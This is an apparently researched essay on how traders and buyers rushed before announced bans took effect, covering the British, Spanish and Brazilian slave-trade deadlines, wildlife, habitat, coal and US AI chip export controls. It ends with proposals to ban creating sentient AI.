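Grenville presented the bill for full abolition on 2 January 1807. In February the Commons backed it by 283 votes to 16. On 6 March Sir Charles Pole proposed delaying the ban until 1812, but he lost by 125 to 17. The king approved the act on 25 March.

The act, in the text printed by pdavis.nl, made the slave trade illegal from 1 May 1807, but a ship that customs had lawfully cleared to leave a port in Great Britain by that day could still collect captives in Africa. The ship had to land them in the West Indies by 1 March 1808, unless capture, an enemy or some other unavoidable cause prevented it. After 1 May, traders owed £100 for each person they bought or sold, and nobody could legally insure a slaving voyage.

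Unlike Charleston's merchants, British owners had ten months to complete a voyage once it had cleared, but a ship that came home after 1 May could not go out for captives again. The 1806 restriction was also still in force, so merchants could not send out newly bought ships in the last weeks. A late rush could therefore involve only the slave ships that were in port and ready to clear.

The act also barred officials from selling people they seized from illegal slave traders, whereas Congress allowed American states to sell such people. But the British government could enlist those it seized in its forces or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years.

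### How much notice the traders had

The law gave merchants very little time between royal assent and the last clearance, but few of them can have been surprised.

| Counting from | To the last clearance, 1 May 1807 | To the last landing, 1 March 1808 |
|---|---|---|
| Commons votes for gradual abolition, April 1792 | 15 years | nearly 16 years |
| Fox's resolution, 10 June 1806 | nearly 11 months | nearly 21 months |
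| Grenville's bill, 2 January 1807 | 4 months | 14 months |
| Royal assent, 25 March 1807 | 5 weeks | 11 months |

The resolution of June 1806 is the best candidate for the announcement date, because both Houses had then committed themselves to a ban with the government's support. Merchants still had to guess when the ban would start, but they had most of a year to prepare existing ships. Five weeks' notice would have been enough only for merchants whose ships were nearly ready.

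*Kitty's Amelia*, which *Abolition of the Slave Trade* identifies as the last legal British slaver, got clearance to leave on 27 April 1807, four days before the deadline for clearance, but did not sail until 27 July. It reached Jamaica with 233 captives on 25 January 1808, five weeks before the last day for landing them. Because an owner could get clearance first and finish preparing the ship afterwards, a rush might have been visible in customs records long before the number of ships at sea rose.

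One ship cannot show that many others did the same, and the broader figures for the British trade do not settle whether departures rose in the spring of 1807. Drescher estimates that an average of 24,900 captives a year reached the British West Indies around 1804 and 1805, but that was before the restrictions.

Yearly totals for all British ships could also mislead, because the measures of 1805 and 1806 had already closed much of the market. According to Hansard, the Duke of Clarence, who opposed the restrictions, told the Lords in May 1806 that more than 22,000 of some 38,000 captives had gone on to foreign colonies. Lord Howick, who took the 1807 bill through the Commons, said the earlier measures had cut off four-sevenths of the trade, nearly the same share. If British voyages fell by half in 1807, the remaining trade to Britain's own colonies could still have grown. The fairest test would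 compare clearances for those colonies in March and April 1807 with the same months of earlier years.

The long wait also gave traders time to plan for the years after the ban. History Today's *The Survival of the Nefarious Slave Trade* describes British traders evading the act within days after it took effect, using ruses they had had some twenty years to work out. By 1810 there were reports of British slavers sailing under foreign flags, much as Dundas had feared in 1792.

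## Cuba before 1820 and Brazil before 1830

After banning its own slave trade, Britain pressed other countries to end theirs. Spain signed a treaty to do so in 1817 and Brazil in 1826, and each treaty gave slave traders more than two years' notice. Buyers in Cuba and Brazil imported captives in very large numbers before the deadlines and far fewer just afterwards, even though they had reason to think that their own officials would do little to enforce a ban the British had demanded.

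### The Spanish treaty of 1817

In July 1814 Spain promised Britain only that it would consider how to end its slave trade. On 23 September 1817 the two governments signed a treaty at Madrid that set the dates, printed in Hansard's *Treaty between his Britannic Majesty and his Catholic Majesty*. In Africa north of the equator, Spanish subjects had to stop buying captives as soon as the governments exchanged ratifications. South of it, they could continue until 30 May 1820. Ships that had lawfully cleared port before that day had until 30 October to complete their voyages.

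Britain agreed to pay Spain £400,000 in London on 20 February 1818. The money was to cover Spanish slave ships Britain had already seized and the losses Spanish traders would suffer from the ban. Havana's slave merchants had been pursuing their own claims, and according to Hansard's *Motion respecting Spanish ships engaged*, their agent, a man named Page, petitioned the House of Commons. But Felipe González (2019), in *Foundation and Growth of the Cuban-Based Transatlantic Slave Trade, 1790-1820*, reports that the money never reached the merchants, so it gave them no reason to accept the ban.

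The treaty let British and Spanish warships search each other's merchant vessels, and it set up two courts with judges from both countries, one at Freetown in Sierra Leone and one at Havana. A warship could detain a vessel only if it found captives on board, so a ship on its way to Africa could not be detained even if its purpose was obvious. On land, a royal decree of December 1817 set the penalty for offenders at confiscation of their property and ten years' imprisonment in the Philippines, but enforcement was left to colonial officials who had lobbied to keep the trade open.

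London and Havana expected different things from the treaty. In February 1818 one of its supporters told the Commons that there could be no slave trade with the West Indies after May 1820 (Hansard). Felipe González writes that Cuba's slave traders knew the colonial government would do almost nothing, and quotes the historian David Murray as saying that Cubans came to see resistance to the treaty as a patriotic duty.

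### Early warnings in Havana

Cuban merchants could tell that a ban was likely even before the treaty. Spain accepted abolition in principle at the peace talks of 1814 and 1815. In November 1815 Francisco de Arango y Parreño, a Cuban who sat on Spain's Council of the Indies, wrote that the slave trade was "about to fall". The royal order that allowed Spanish subjects to import captives, issued in 1804 for twelve years, was also close to expiring. When it ran out in April 1816, Cuba's governor kept the trade open without an answer from Madrid. The king approved this later that year, and in February 1817 he formally let the trade continue on the old terms.

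The Spanish government helped traders bring in slaves before the ban took effect. In March 1817 it let slave ships sail directly to Africa from Matanzas, a port near new sugar plantations. In January 1818, after signing the treaty, the king instructed merchants to use the remaining time to obtain more slaves, and he kept their exemptions from import duty.

As in the Danish islands, officials wanted more women brought in before the supply ended. Cuban planters had long preferred men. Arango had argued in 1811 that raising a child on a plantation until the child could work cost more than buying a person of the same age. By 1815 some Cubans were discussing breeding camps. The colonial government agreed that a third of the captives on each ship should be female, but never enforced the rule. Merchants then asked the king for a later deadline so they could bring in more women, and he refused.

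### Cuba's imports around the deadline

Felipe González used Havana newspapers, customs lists and port records to count yearly landings, and added hundreds of new details to SlaveVoyages. The table combines these counts with an estimate for the first five years after the ban.

| Year | Captives landed in Cuba | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 6,735 | |
| 1813 | 5,837 | |
| 1814 | 4,814 | Spain promises Britain to consider a ban |
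| 1815 | 11,475 | The Napoleonic wars end |
| 1816 | 23,046 | The royal permission of 1804 expires |
| 1817 | 34,944 | Treaty signed in September |
| 1818 | 25,949 | |
| 1819 | 25,181 | |
| 1820 | 28,608 | Trade illegal from 30 May, last landings by 30 October |
| 1821–1825 | 12,832 a year | |

The 1817 peak came too early for the treaty to have caused it. News of the signing had to cross the Atlantic, and even a quick slaving voyage took months. The *Nueva María* left Havana in June 1817 for the Rio Pongo, in what is now Guinea, and returned in October. A merchant who sent out a ship on hearing of the treaty could not have landed captives before 1818.

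Slave landings in Cuba doubled in 1816 and grew by half again in 1817. The naturalist Alexander von Humboldt, who had visited Cuba in 1800 and 1804, wrote that the trade redoubled once Britain and Spain had agreed on the ban, but the increase began before the agreement. If the approaching ban caused it, merchants must have been responding to the earlier warnings. Felipe González thinks they were, and attributes the record landings of 1817 to merchants fitting out as many voyages as they could.

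Imports fell by a quarter in 1818. The partial ban north of the equator, which Humboldt dates from 22 November 1817, probably contributed. The nearest African markets were there, so legal voyages now had to go further south. The ship *Junta Central*, which Havana merchants sent in 1809 to the coast between Calabar and Angola, took almost a year to return. Some captains ignored the ban, and in late 1819 the new court at Freetown condemned Spanish ships caught at the Gallinas, a slave market in the south of present-day Sierra Leone.

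The clearest sign of a last-minute rush is in 1820. If captains landed all their captives by the legal limit of 30 October, they brought about 2,900 people a month to Cuba, over a third more than in 1819 and nearly as many as in 1817. The size of the increase is uncertain because voyage records for 1819 and 1820 are incomplete and some ships may have arrived after October. French ships also brought nearly 6,000 captives around this time. The Spanish deadline did not apply to the ships' owners, but they were about to lose a legal market.

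Ships from Africa landed about 137,300 people in Cuba from 1816 to 1820. At the slave trade's average death rate, about 19,000 more died on the crossing. Others died while waiting on the African coast. In early 1817 the British navy blockaded the Rio Pongo and captured the *Esperanza*, owned by the Havana trader Daniel Botefeur, before it had taken any captives aboard. The captives meant for the ship stayed with John Ormond, a local dealer. In August Ormond wrote to Botefeur that there was "nothing but hunger" in the country, and that many captives had died and others had run away. Botefeur had already sent the *Nueva María*, which took on some survivors and landed 320 people in Havana.

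### Peace, sugar and a Cuban slave fleet

Peace could have produced much of this increase without a ban. Cuba's imports had fallen whenever Spain was at war with Britain, which supplied many of Cuba's captives directly or through other colonies. When the two countries made peace in 1802, landings in Cuba rose from 2,622 to 15,998 in one year, although no ban was expected. They averaged about 12,100 a year until the two countries went to war again.

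In the earlier peace, slave imports fell by a third after the first year, as one would expect once planters had made up for postponed purchases. But in the peace after 1815, they stayed above 23,000 every year from 1816 to 1820 and averaged about 27,500. If peace alone would have brought the trade back to its level of 1802–1804, something else accounts for about 77,000 of the people imported over those five years.

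But Cuban planters needed more workers than in 1804, because they had steadily expanded their sugar estates after the revolt in Saint-Domingue destroyed their main competitor. Profits from slave trading paid for some of this expansion. *Cuba as a Center of the Atlantic Slave Trade* (Force and Venegas Fornias, 2025) describes slave traders who made large fortunes between 1808 and 1820 and reinvested them in plantations.

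British and American abolition had also changed who brought captives to Cuba. Most suppliers before 1808 were foreigners, and when Britain and the United States banned the trade, Cuban slave imports fell from 5,385 in 1807 to 1,674 the next year. Havana merchants responded by organising their own voyages. The firm Cuesta y Manzanal sent young Spaniards to Africa with experienced traders to learn how to buy captives. American traders moved their business to Cuba and sailed under Spanish flags with nominal Spanish owners. By 1815 Havana had its own ships, captains who knew the African coast, and foreign lenders willing to finance voyages. War had kept this new trade small, and after peace came it grew far beyond the level of 1804.

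The late 1820s offer another baseline, since Cuba was then at peace and had both a large sugar economy and its own slave traders. About 16,400 captives a year reached the island between 1826 and 1830. The five years before the ban brought in about 55,000 more people than that rate would have, or 40 per cent of all arrivals in those five years. This baseline may be too low, because the ban must have reduced imports in the late 1820s, or too high, because planters had more land under cultivation by then.

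### The Brazilian convention of 1826

Brazil declared independence from Portugal in 1822 and wanted Britain to recognise it. In *Fugas escravas e tráfico de africanos no Rio de Janeiro, Brasil (1822-1855)*, Lima and Gomes (2025) explain that British pressure to end the slave trade was strongest during the negotiations over recognition. Brazilian traders therefore had some warning before the two governments signed a convention in Rio de Janeiro on 23 November 1826.

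Brazil's convention with Britain, published in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Carta de Lei de 23 de Novembro de 1826*, made the slave trade illegal for Brazilians three years after the exchange of ratifications, and anyone who continued after that would be guilty of piracy. Unlike the Spanish treaty, the convention included no payment, and its articles gave no extra time for ships already at sea. It renewed Britain's earlier treaties with Portugal, under which the trade north of the equator was already illegal.

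George IV ratified the convention on 28 February 1827, and the governments had until 23 March to exchange ratifications in London. UK Parliament's *An Act to carry into Execution a Convention*, passed that July, confirms that they met this deadline. UK Parliament's *Rio de Janerio*, a list of treaties, gives 13 March 1830 as the day the convention came into force, so the exchange must have taken place on 13 March 1827. Traders had exactly three years from then, or almost forty months from the signing.

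Few Brazilians wanted the ban. Three days after the signing, Robert Gordon, the British minister in Rio, warned London that the convention would be "in the highest degree unpopular", and he later admitted that Brazil had conceded it against the wishes of the whole empire (both quoted in Leslie Bethell's chapter *Brazil and the slave trade, 1827–1839*, 2010). Mesquita's *Uma questão nacional* (2018) finds that Brazil's ruling class responded to foreign pressure in ways that protected its own interests and weakened the pressure. A planter following politics in these years could reasonably have doubted that Brazilian officials would pursue smugglers.

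### The rise and fall of imports to Brazil

Brazil was a much larger market than Cuba. It received about 48,000 captives in 1817, when the trade south of the equator had no end date. Lima and Gomes describe enormous growth in the 1820s, with landings at Rio peaking at the end of the decade. On the usual estimates, about 50,000 Africans landed in Brazil in 1830 and a little over 6,000 in 1831.

The trade was legal for only the first ten weeks of 1830, so landings would have had to average nearly 5,000 people a week for everyone in that year's figure to arrive by 13 March. More probably, many came later, on ships that were at sea when the deadline passed or whose owners ignored it. The fall in 1831 is also steep enough to doubt, since smugglers had every reason to hide their landings. Even in legal years, the records are thinner than those for the North Atlantic. SlaveVoyages has fewer sources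 for each Portuguese voyage in the South Atlantic, because winds and currents kept these ships away from other nations' ports, where officials might have recorded them.

Newspaper notices that slaveholders in Rio placed for people who had escaped are separate evidence of the surge. Lima and Gomes collected about 8,200 notices published in two newspapers between 1821 and 1855. They read one issue from every ten days and estimated each year's total by multiplying the average number of notices per issue by the number of issues printed that year. Notices in the *Diário do Rio de Janeiro* reached an exceptionally high peak in 1829 and 1830. In the *Jornal do Commercio*, a newer paper, they peaked in 1830.

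The number of notices followed the landings far more closely than it followed the size of the city's enslaved population. Lima and Gomes conclude that many of those who escaped had just arrived in Brazil. Repeated notices inflate the totals, and the *Diário* later lost advertisers to its rival, so the long decline in its notices exaggerates the fall in escapes. Neither problem explains why notices in both papers peaked just as landings did.

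Several of the causes that complicate the Cuban case are much weaker in Brazil. The Napoleonic wars had been over for more than ten years. British abolition had disrupted the South Atlantic trade less than the trade to Cuba, because Portuguese and Brazilian merchants already ran most of it and could continue legally. Brazil's independence matters mainly because it gave Britain the chance to demand a ban.

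Coffee is the strongest rival explanation for the surge. Planters were clearing land for it in the Paraíba valley, inland from Rio, and would have bought more people in the 1820s even without a deadline. But coffee planting kept expanding after 1830, so it cannot explain why imports collapsed. The peak at the end of the grace period and the sudden fall after it suggest that the deadline at least changed when planters bought people. Without it, they would probably have spread some of the purchases of 1828 to 1830 over the following years.

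### Enforcement or a full market

Imports may have fallen because of the law or because planters had already bought the people they wanted. Prices of enslaved people after the deadline would help distinguish these explanations, since an effective ban would raise prices and a glut would lower them. The number and timing of landings are weaker evidence.

Brazil's parliament passed its own ban only on 7 November 1831, when it also made it illegal to buy newly imported Africans. Landings had already been very low for most of that year, so this law cannot have caused most of the fall. The remaining explanations are the treaty, which exposed Brazilian ships to British seizure, and the large purchases of the previous years.

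The traders' behaviour suggests that the legal change did matter. In a separate article, Mesquita follows José Bernardino de Sá and Manoel Pinto da Fonseca, two Portuguese men who had held subordinate positions in the legal trade. From 1831 they took the place left by its leading merchants and came to control the trade to south-eastern Brazil. A temporary lack of buyers would have given established merchants a reason to wait, but would not easily explain why they let their former subordinates take over. Fear of losing their ships or standing explains it better. Lima and Gomes also think the prohibition had real effects in the early 1830s, before smuggling gained momentum from 1835.

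In Cuba, the count of enslaved people arriving at Havana fell from 17,147 in 1820 to 4,122 in 1821. Humboldt printed the second figure under 1820 by mistake, which made imports seem to collapse in the year of the deadline. An estimate that allows for smuggling and other ports shows a smaller drop, from about 27,500 people a year before the ban to 12,800 a year in the five years after it. Imports then rose to 16,400 a year in the late 1820s, although the trade was still illegal.

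This recovery is consistent with the market having been oversupplied in 1821. Many of the people bought before the ban would have died by the late 1820s, and planters who had been able to wait would have needed to replace them. The law may also have frightened traders at first, then lost its effect as they learned that officials would tolerate them. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

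### Stocking up before a ban that might fail

Cuba's slave traders rushed to complete legal voyages while also preparing to smuggle. Both made sense because a ban that colonial officials ignored could still make captives more expensive. From May 1820 a British warship could seize any Spanish ship carrying people from Africa, so shipowners had to allow for that risk in their prices. Smugglers might also have to bribe officials or land people on remote beaches. A Cuban planter could therefore be confident that captives would still be for sale in 1821 but expect to pay more for them. Buying early protected him against that rise at little cost, because the captives' forced labour usually covered the expense of holding them.

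Merchants had a stronger reason to hurry than planters did because the ban directly threatened their ships. In 1818, the Havana merchants who asked for a few more months complained that their competitors in Brazil and Portugal could go on trading after they had to stop. Their request strongly suggests that they expected the deadline to affect their costs. In Brazil, the leading merchants gave up their positions in the trade after 1830, and some of those who hurried may have expected the ban to end their business altogether.

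## Measured responses to later announced limits, from wildlife to AI chips

Slave-trade records rarely show what buyers would have done without a deadline. Better data exist on more recent limits on wildlife, land use, fuel and computer chips, and some researchers could compare people who faced a limit with similar people who did not. These cases are evidence only of how people respond to advance notice of a limit, and the harm involved is not comparable to that of the slave trade.

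### Wildlife: the year before a ban

Most international bans on wildlife trade come from CITES, a 1970s treaty on trade in endangered species. As The Wire Science's *Are Wildlife Trade Bans Doing the Opposite of What They Intend?* explains, member countries meet every two or three years, and a ban on commercial trade in a species needs two-thirds of the votes. Because countries submit their proposals before the meeting, traders learn of a possible ban months before it can start.

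In *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?*, Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues (2007) studied trade in species between the proposal of a ban and the date it took effect. This period generally lasts 240 to 420 days, and legal trade in the species tends to spike during it, according to *Wildlife trade bans can increase trading* (2007), a summary of the study. Conservationists had worried since 1985 that a stricter listing might make a species more valuable to traders, but nobody had checked this across many species before this study.

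Kleinmann's tortoise is an extreme example. Traders sold about 2,800 in 1994, the year before a ban took effect. That was half of the estimated adult population, so trade during a single year of notice may have done much of the damage the ban was meant to prevent.

The spikes are hard to interpret for two reasons. Some traders may have been selling animals they already held, which would not have increased the number taken from the wild. Rivalan and his co-authors said that only field work could show the effect on wild populations. Countries are also most likely to propose a ban when trade in a species is growing, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

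Apart from Rivalan's study, there is little evidence of a rush before wildlife bans. Conrad (2012) warns in *Trade bans* that poaching and prices may rise sharply when governments merely announce a ban, but cites Rivalan's study in support. Kubo, Mieno and colleagues (2025) note in *Banning Wildlife Trade Can Boost the Unregulated Trade of Threatened Species* that few studies of wildlife bans have used methods that can separate cause from coincidence. Their own study uses eleven years of online sales data to test bans on three threatened species in Japan, but it examines the bans' side effects rather than a rush beforehand.

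A ban can still work in the long run after a rush. Emory University (2022) reports research finding that a ban reduced a mammal species' chance of being endangered or worse by up to 17 per cent, compared with species that could still be traded. For reptiles, including Kleinmann's tortoise, bans were associated with worse conservation status. The Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, summarises a 2023 study of species under CITES bans or restrictions. In countries that enforced the rules strictly, populations grew by 22 per cent within six to ten years of listing and by 66 per cent after twenty years.

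Bans can also make early purchases very profitable. After a 1977 ban on trade in black rhinos, the price of rhino horn rose tenfold in two years, according to The Wire Science. In the earlier invented example about slave buyers, the price rose by only half. Horn also costs almost nothing to store, so a trader could have bought it well before the ban and still made money.

### Land: cutting pines before the woodpeckers arrive

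The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to kill a listed animal or damage its habitat, even on private land. But the habitat rule applies only where the species lives. If the species could live on an owner's land but doesn't yet, the owner can legally make the land unsuitable.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, measured how often forest owners in North Carolina destroyed habitat to keep away the red-cockaded woodpecker. The bird usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and feeds in pines as young as 30. Federal guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Protecting 200 acres would have cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber.

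The government had listed the bird in 1970, so these owners weren't responding to a new announcement. They faced a continuing risk that woodpeckers would move in, which depended on where their land was, because the birds may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Lueck and Michael therefore compared 1,199 forest plots with different numbers of colonies nearby, accounting for the age, species and value of the trees, the quality of the site and the type of owner. Surveyors had visited each plot in 1984 and 1990.

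The estimated chance that an owner would cut a 50-year-old stand of trees during those six years was 44.1 per cent with no woodpeckers within 15 miles and 50.9 per cent with 171 colonies within that distance. Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees 3.3 years younger on average than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners changed their plans completely than that every owner cut slightly early. Ben Cone, for example, began cutting his pines at 40 years instead of 80.

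The total effect was moderate. Owners cut about 5,100 to 15,100 extra acres of pine, enough to support 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies under ideal conditions. The Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers, had 371 active colonies in 1990. Lueck and Michael could not tell whether the law destroyed more habitat than it saved, because it also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting old trees.

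One weakness in the result is that the number of colonies within five miles had no statistically significant effect, although the risk should have been greatest there. One possible reason is that some plots that close already had woodpeckers, so their owners could not legally cut. Areas with many woodpeckers may also have differed in ways the study did not measure. But Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, separately found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear everything when they did.

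Early cutting seems to have faded when the rule became less costly. Lueck and Michael (2004) found it in data from the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. In 1992 the government drafted rules that roughly halved the acreage required for each colony, and in 1995 it began the Safe Harbor programme, which promised no further restrictions to owners who protected an agreed number of birds. It is less clear which owners had been cutting early. Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found that timber companies responded to the risk but other private owners did not.

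Two other cases from North Carolina did begin with an announcement. In the spring of 1999, after state regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners rushed to dig ditches. Within a few months they had developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as in a normal year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. The report includes no comparison with another state, but ordinary growth could hardly explain so large an increase.

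*Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes the other case. When federal officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes that they were mapping woodpecker habitat, owners applied for permits to clear their lots. They only needed someone to cut down the trees, not ships or suppliers, so even very short notice gave them enough time to act.

### Coal and the green paradox

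The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in 2008 that climate policies could make emissions worse by giving the owners of fossil fuels a reason to sell sooner, an effect he called the green paradox. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mine owner can make a profit of $10 by selling a ton of coal today, or expects to make $16.30 by selling it in ten years, and that money earns 5 per cent a year. The later profit is then worth $10 today, so the owner has no reason to hurry.

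If the government announces a limit on coal that will reduce the later profit to $12, that profit is worth only about $7.40 today, so the owner does better to sell now. When many owners do this, coal becomes cheaper, and power stations burn more of it before the limit starts. Sellers would cause this rush because they expect prices to fall after the limit, whereas buyers caused the rush before a slave-trade ban because they expected prices to rise.

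Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf first tested this theory with real data in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (2012), published in the *European Economic Review* in 2014. They studied the US Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide emissions from coal-burning power plants. The government proposed the program in the summer of 1989, and President George H. W. Bush signed it into law on 15 November 1990. It took effect on 1 January 1995 for 263 generating units with high emissions, which gave their owners just over four years' notice. Investors seem to have believed the plan from the start, since coal companies' share prices fell when Bush presented it.

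The theory predicted that between the announcement and the limit, coal would become cheaper, plants would burn more of it, and they would choose coal with more sulphur, because the owners of high-sulphur coal had the most to lose after 1995. To test the last two predictions, the study compared monthly coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994 at plants that faced the 1995 limit with deliveries at other coal plants in the same states. Many of the comparison plants were already under federal emission limits and had little freedom to respond.

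Only the first prediction was correct. On the spot market, where plants buy coal for prompt delivery, the price was about 9 per cent lower in 1990–1992 than in 1987–1989, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40 per cent. But plants facing the limit did not, on the whole, burn more coal than the others. They also began buying cleaner coal on the spot market in 1991, four years before they had to.

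The price evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares earlier years with later ones, without a comparison group of mines that the law did not affect. Prices in 1993 and 1994 were back at about their 1987–1989 level. Di Maria and colleagues suggest that a seven-month miners' strike caused the recovery. Including those two years makes the fall after the announcement a little over half as large as it is without them.

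Plants that bought more than 40 per cent of their coal on the spot market did respond as the theory predicts, increasing their purchases by roughly 14 to 17 per cent compared with other plants facing the same limit. Most plants could not take full advantage of a lower price because most coal moved under contracts that lasted about ten years. Many plants were also already running near full capacity. Building a new plant to use cheap coal for four years would have made no sense, and some states required plants to get early approval of their plans for meeting the limit.

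The limit's design also gave plants little reason to hurry. The limit applied to emissions, so coal that a plant bought early and burned after 1995 still counted. Plants received free permits to emit sulphur dioxide based on how much fuel they had burned in 1985–1987, before the announcement, so burning more coal in the early 1990s earned them no extra permits.

Di Maria and colleagues conclude that no green paradox occurred in this case, but they don't think one can be ruled out for climate policy. Many large emitters have had no strict limits, so they could buy any coal or oil that owners sold early. The study also mentions a model by Smulders and colleagues in which emissions rise for another reason, because companies expecting a limit invest in plant and machinery beforehand. There is little other evidence. In *Going Full Circle*, Di Maria and colleagues describe most of the work that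 followed Sinn's as stylised theory that does not assess how much these effects matter for real policies.

### AI chips before US export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded with weaker versions for Chinese buyers. KrASIA's *ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a republished Nikkei Asia report, describes how Nvidia replaced the H100 with the H800 after the 2022 controls, and then with the still weaker H20 after the government tightened them. Each round of controls gave Chinese companies more reason to expect another.

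Chinese companies also prepared for US limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. *Chinese firms stock high-end Samsung chips amid pending US curbs* (Reuters, August 2024) reported that Huawei, Baidu and other companies had been stockpiling this memory since early that year, before any rule had appeared. One Reuters source said that China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half of 2024.

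That share is weak evidence of a surge because the report gives no earlier figure to compare it with. Chinese companies would also have depended heavily on Samsung even if they had not expected new controls. Only two other companies made the memory. Micron had stopped selling it to China the year before, and SK Hynix had sold out for 2024. Chinese buyers mostly wanted an older type, which may have been easier to obtain.

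The figures for the H20 are better. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Buyers had no formal grace period, but a Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia that the whole industry had expected the rule, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had begun preparing for such a rule in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (2025) links their purchases to a US ban due to start in May, so some buyers may have thought they had a few more weeks.

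The table shows how much they ordered and how much they received.

| H20 chips for China | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped in 2024, about one million chips | about $12 billion | Fortune (2025) |
| Ordered in January–March 2025 | at least $16 billion | Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* |
| Sold from 27 January 2025 until the licence rule | $4.6 billion | Nvidia (2025) |
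| Not shipped that quarter because of the rule | $2.5 billion | Nvidia |

In three months in early 2025, Chinese companies ordered more from Nvidia than it had shipped in all of 2024. Tom's Hardware says they quadrupled their purchases, but this compares their orders with average quarterly sales in 2024, and Nvidia had not delivered most of the orders.

Deliveries grew much less. H20 sales in the 73 days before the rule ran at a rate of about $5.7 billion a quarter, compared with an average of $3 billion in 2024, or perhaps $4 billion if sales began only in the spring. But Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter was $44.1 billion, about 35 per cent above its quarterly average for the previous financial year (an average calculated from China's sales and China's share of the total). The same growth from the 2024 average would have brought H20 sales to between $4 billion and $5.4 billion, so ordinary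 growth could explain most of what Nvidia delivered.

It explains the orders less well. With the $2.5 billion that Nvidia could not ship, H20 sales for the quarter would have been $7.1 billion, well above that range. Demand in China was also growing because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released AI models in early 2025 that were cheap to run, and many businesses wanted chips to run them. Fortune and The Standard's *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* both attribute the orders that February to DeepSeek.

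Fear of being cut off explains the rush for chips by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent better than DeepSeek's success does. The companies began preparing in 2024, before that success, and asked for about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May. If they had only wanted to serve more users, they could have spread deliveries over the year. Some orders may also have exceeded the buyers' real needs, since H3C, a large server maker, was warning of shortages, and companies that expect to receive only part of an order have reason to ask for more.

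The deliveries also fell short because Nvidia could not supply a year's worth of chips in a few months. When the rule arrived, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy, so more chips were evidently on the way. With several months' more notice, a much larger share of the orders would probably have reached China.

The controls let Chinese companies keep the chips they already had. In 2025 those companies were still training large models on H100s and H800s bought before the earlier restrictions, according to an engineer quoted by KrASIA. Hardware bought before a limit on sentient AI could be just as useful to a developer afterwards. The companies were also looking for ways to use Nvidia chips outside China, and Chinese data centres were testing Huawei chips. A supplier who met ByteDance and Alibaba after the rule found them "very calm".

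### Which conditions went with a strong response

The cases differ in whether people could keep the benefit of acting early, how easily supply could grow, and how certain the limit was.

| Case | Did acting early escape the limit? | Could supply grow in time? | Was the date known? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinmann's tortoise, 1994 | Yes | Yes, from the wild | Roughly, once proposed | Half the adult population sold in a year |
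| Wetlands, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Roughly, once proposed | 15 to 20 times a normal year |
| Pine forest, 1984–1990 | Yes | Yes | No | Chance of cutting up by 7 percentage points |
| Coal, 1990–1994 | No | Only for some plants | Yes | No overall rise in use |
| H20 chips, early 2025 | Yes | Only partly | No | Orders above a year's supply, smaller rise in deliveries |

People do not seem to have needed a fixed date to act early. Forest owners and Chinese chip buyers acted on a risk with no fixed date, while the coal limit had the firmest date of the five and the weakest response. The owners and buyers only had to believe that a limit was likely and would hurt them. A firm date may still affect when people act, since a buyer who knows it can wait until shortly before the limit takes effect.

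The exemption for existing holdings looks more important. The new rules exempted tortoises already imported, fields already drained and chips already in Chinese data centres, but not coal already in a power station's yard. How long the goods last also matters, because an exemption is worth little if they spoil or become obsolete soon after the deadline. AI chips lose value as better ones appear, but they lose it more slowly for buyers whom controls prevent from getting the better ones.

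The form of the rush depended largely on spare supply. Owners of trees and wetlands could act by themselves, and they changed the land within months or a few years. Where buyers depended on a manufacturer, orders rose much faster than deliveries. The coal study gives the best evidence for this because it compares plants under the same law and deadline, and only those not tied to long contracts bought more.

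Five cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, particularly because coal differed from the others in several ways. Journalists and researchers are also more likely to write about a rush than about a deadline that passed without one, so rushes are probably less common than this list suggests.

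## Whether a future limit on sentient AI would set off a rush

Philosophers and campaigners have called for a ban on creating sentient AI. The most similar bills of 2025 and 2026 instead cover matters such as how capable AI may become and whether a machine can be a legal person, so developers have not yet faced a deadline for creating sentient AI. Any prediction about whether they would rush to beat one has to be based on how slave traders, landowners and chip buyers behaved before other limits took effect.

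### Proposals to limit sentient AI

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might one day far outnumber humans, and some of them might suffer. Science has no good theory of consciousness or suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk, and Metzinger thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk blindly. New research could shorten or extend the ban.

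*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that the argument rests on a category error, which usually means attributing to one kind of thing a property that only another kind can have. If the error is to think that machines could suffer, a ban would have nothing to prevent, but whether they could is the point in dispute.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience*, supports a ban for at least the short and medium term. It argues mainly that governments can lift a ban later but would find it hard to close an industry that already profits from sentient machines. It also proposes a narrower ban on creating artificial suffering, on the grounds that hardly anyone would argue for a right to create it.

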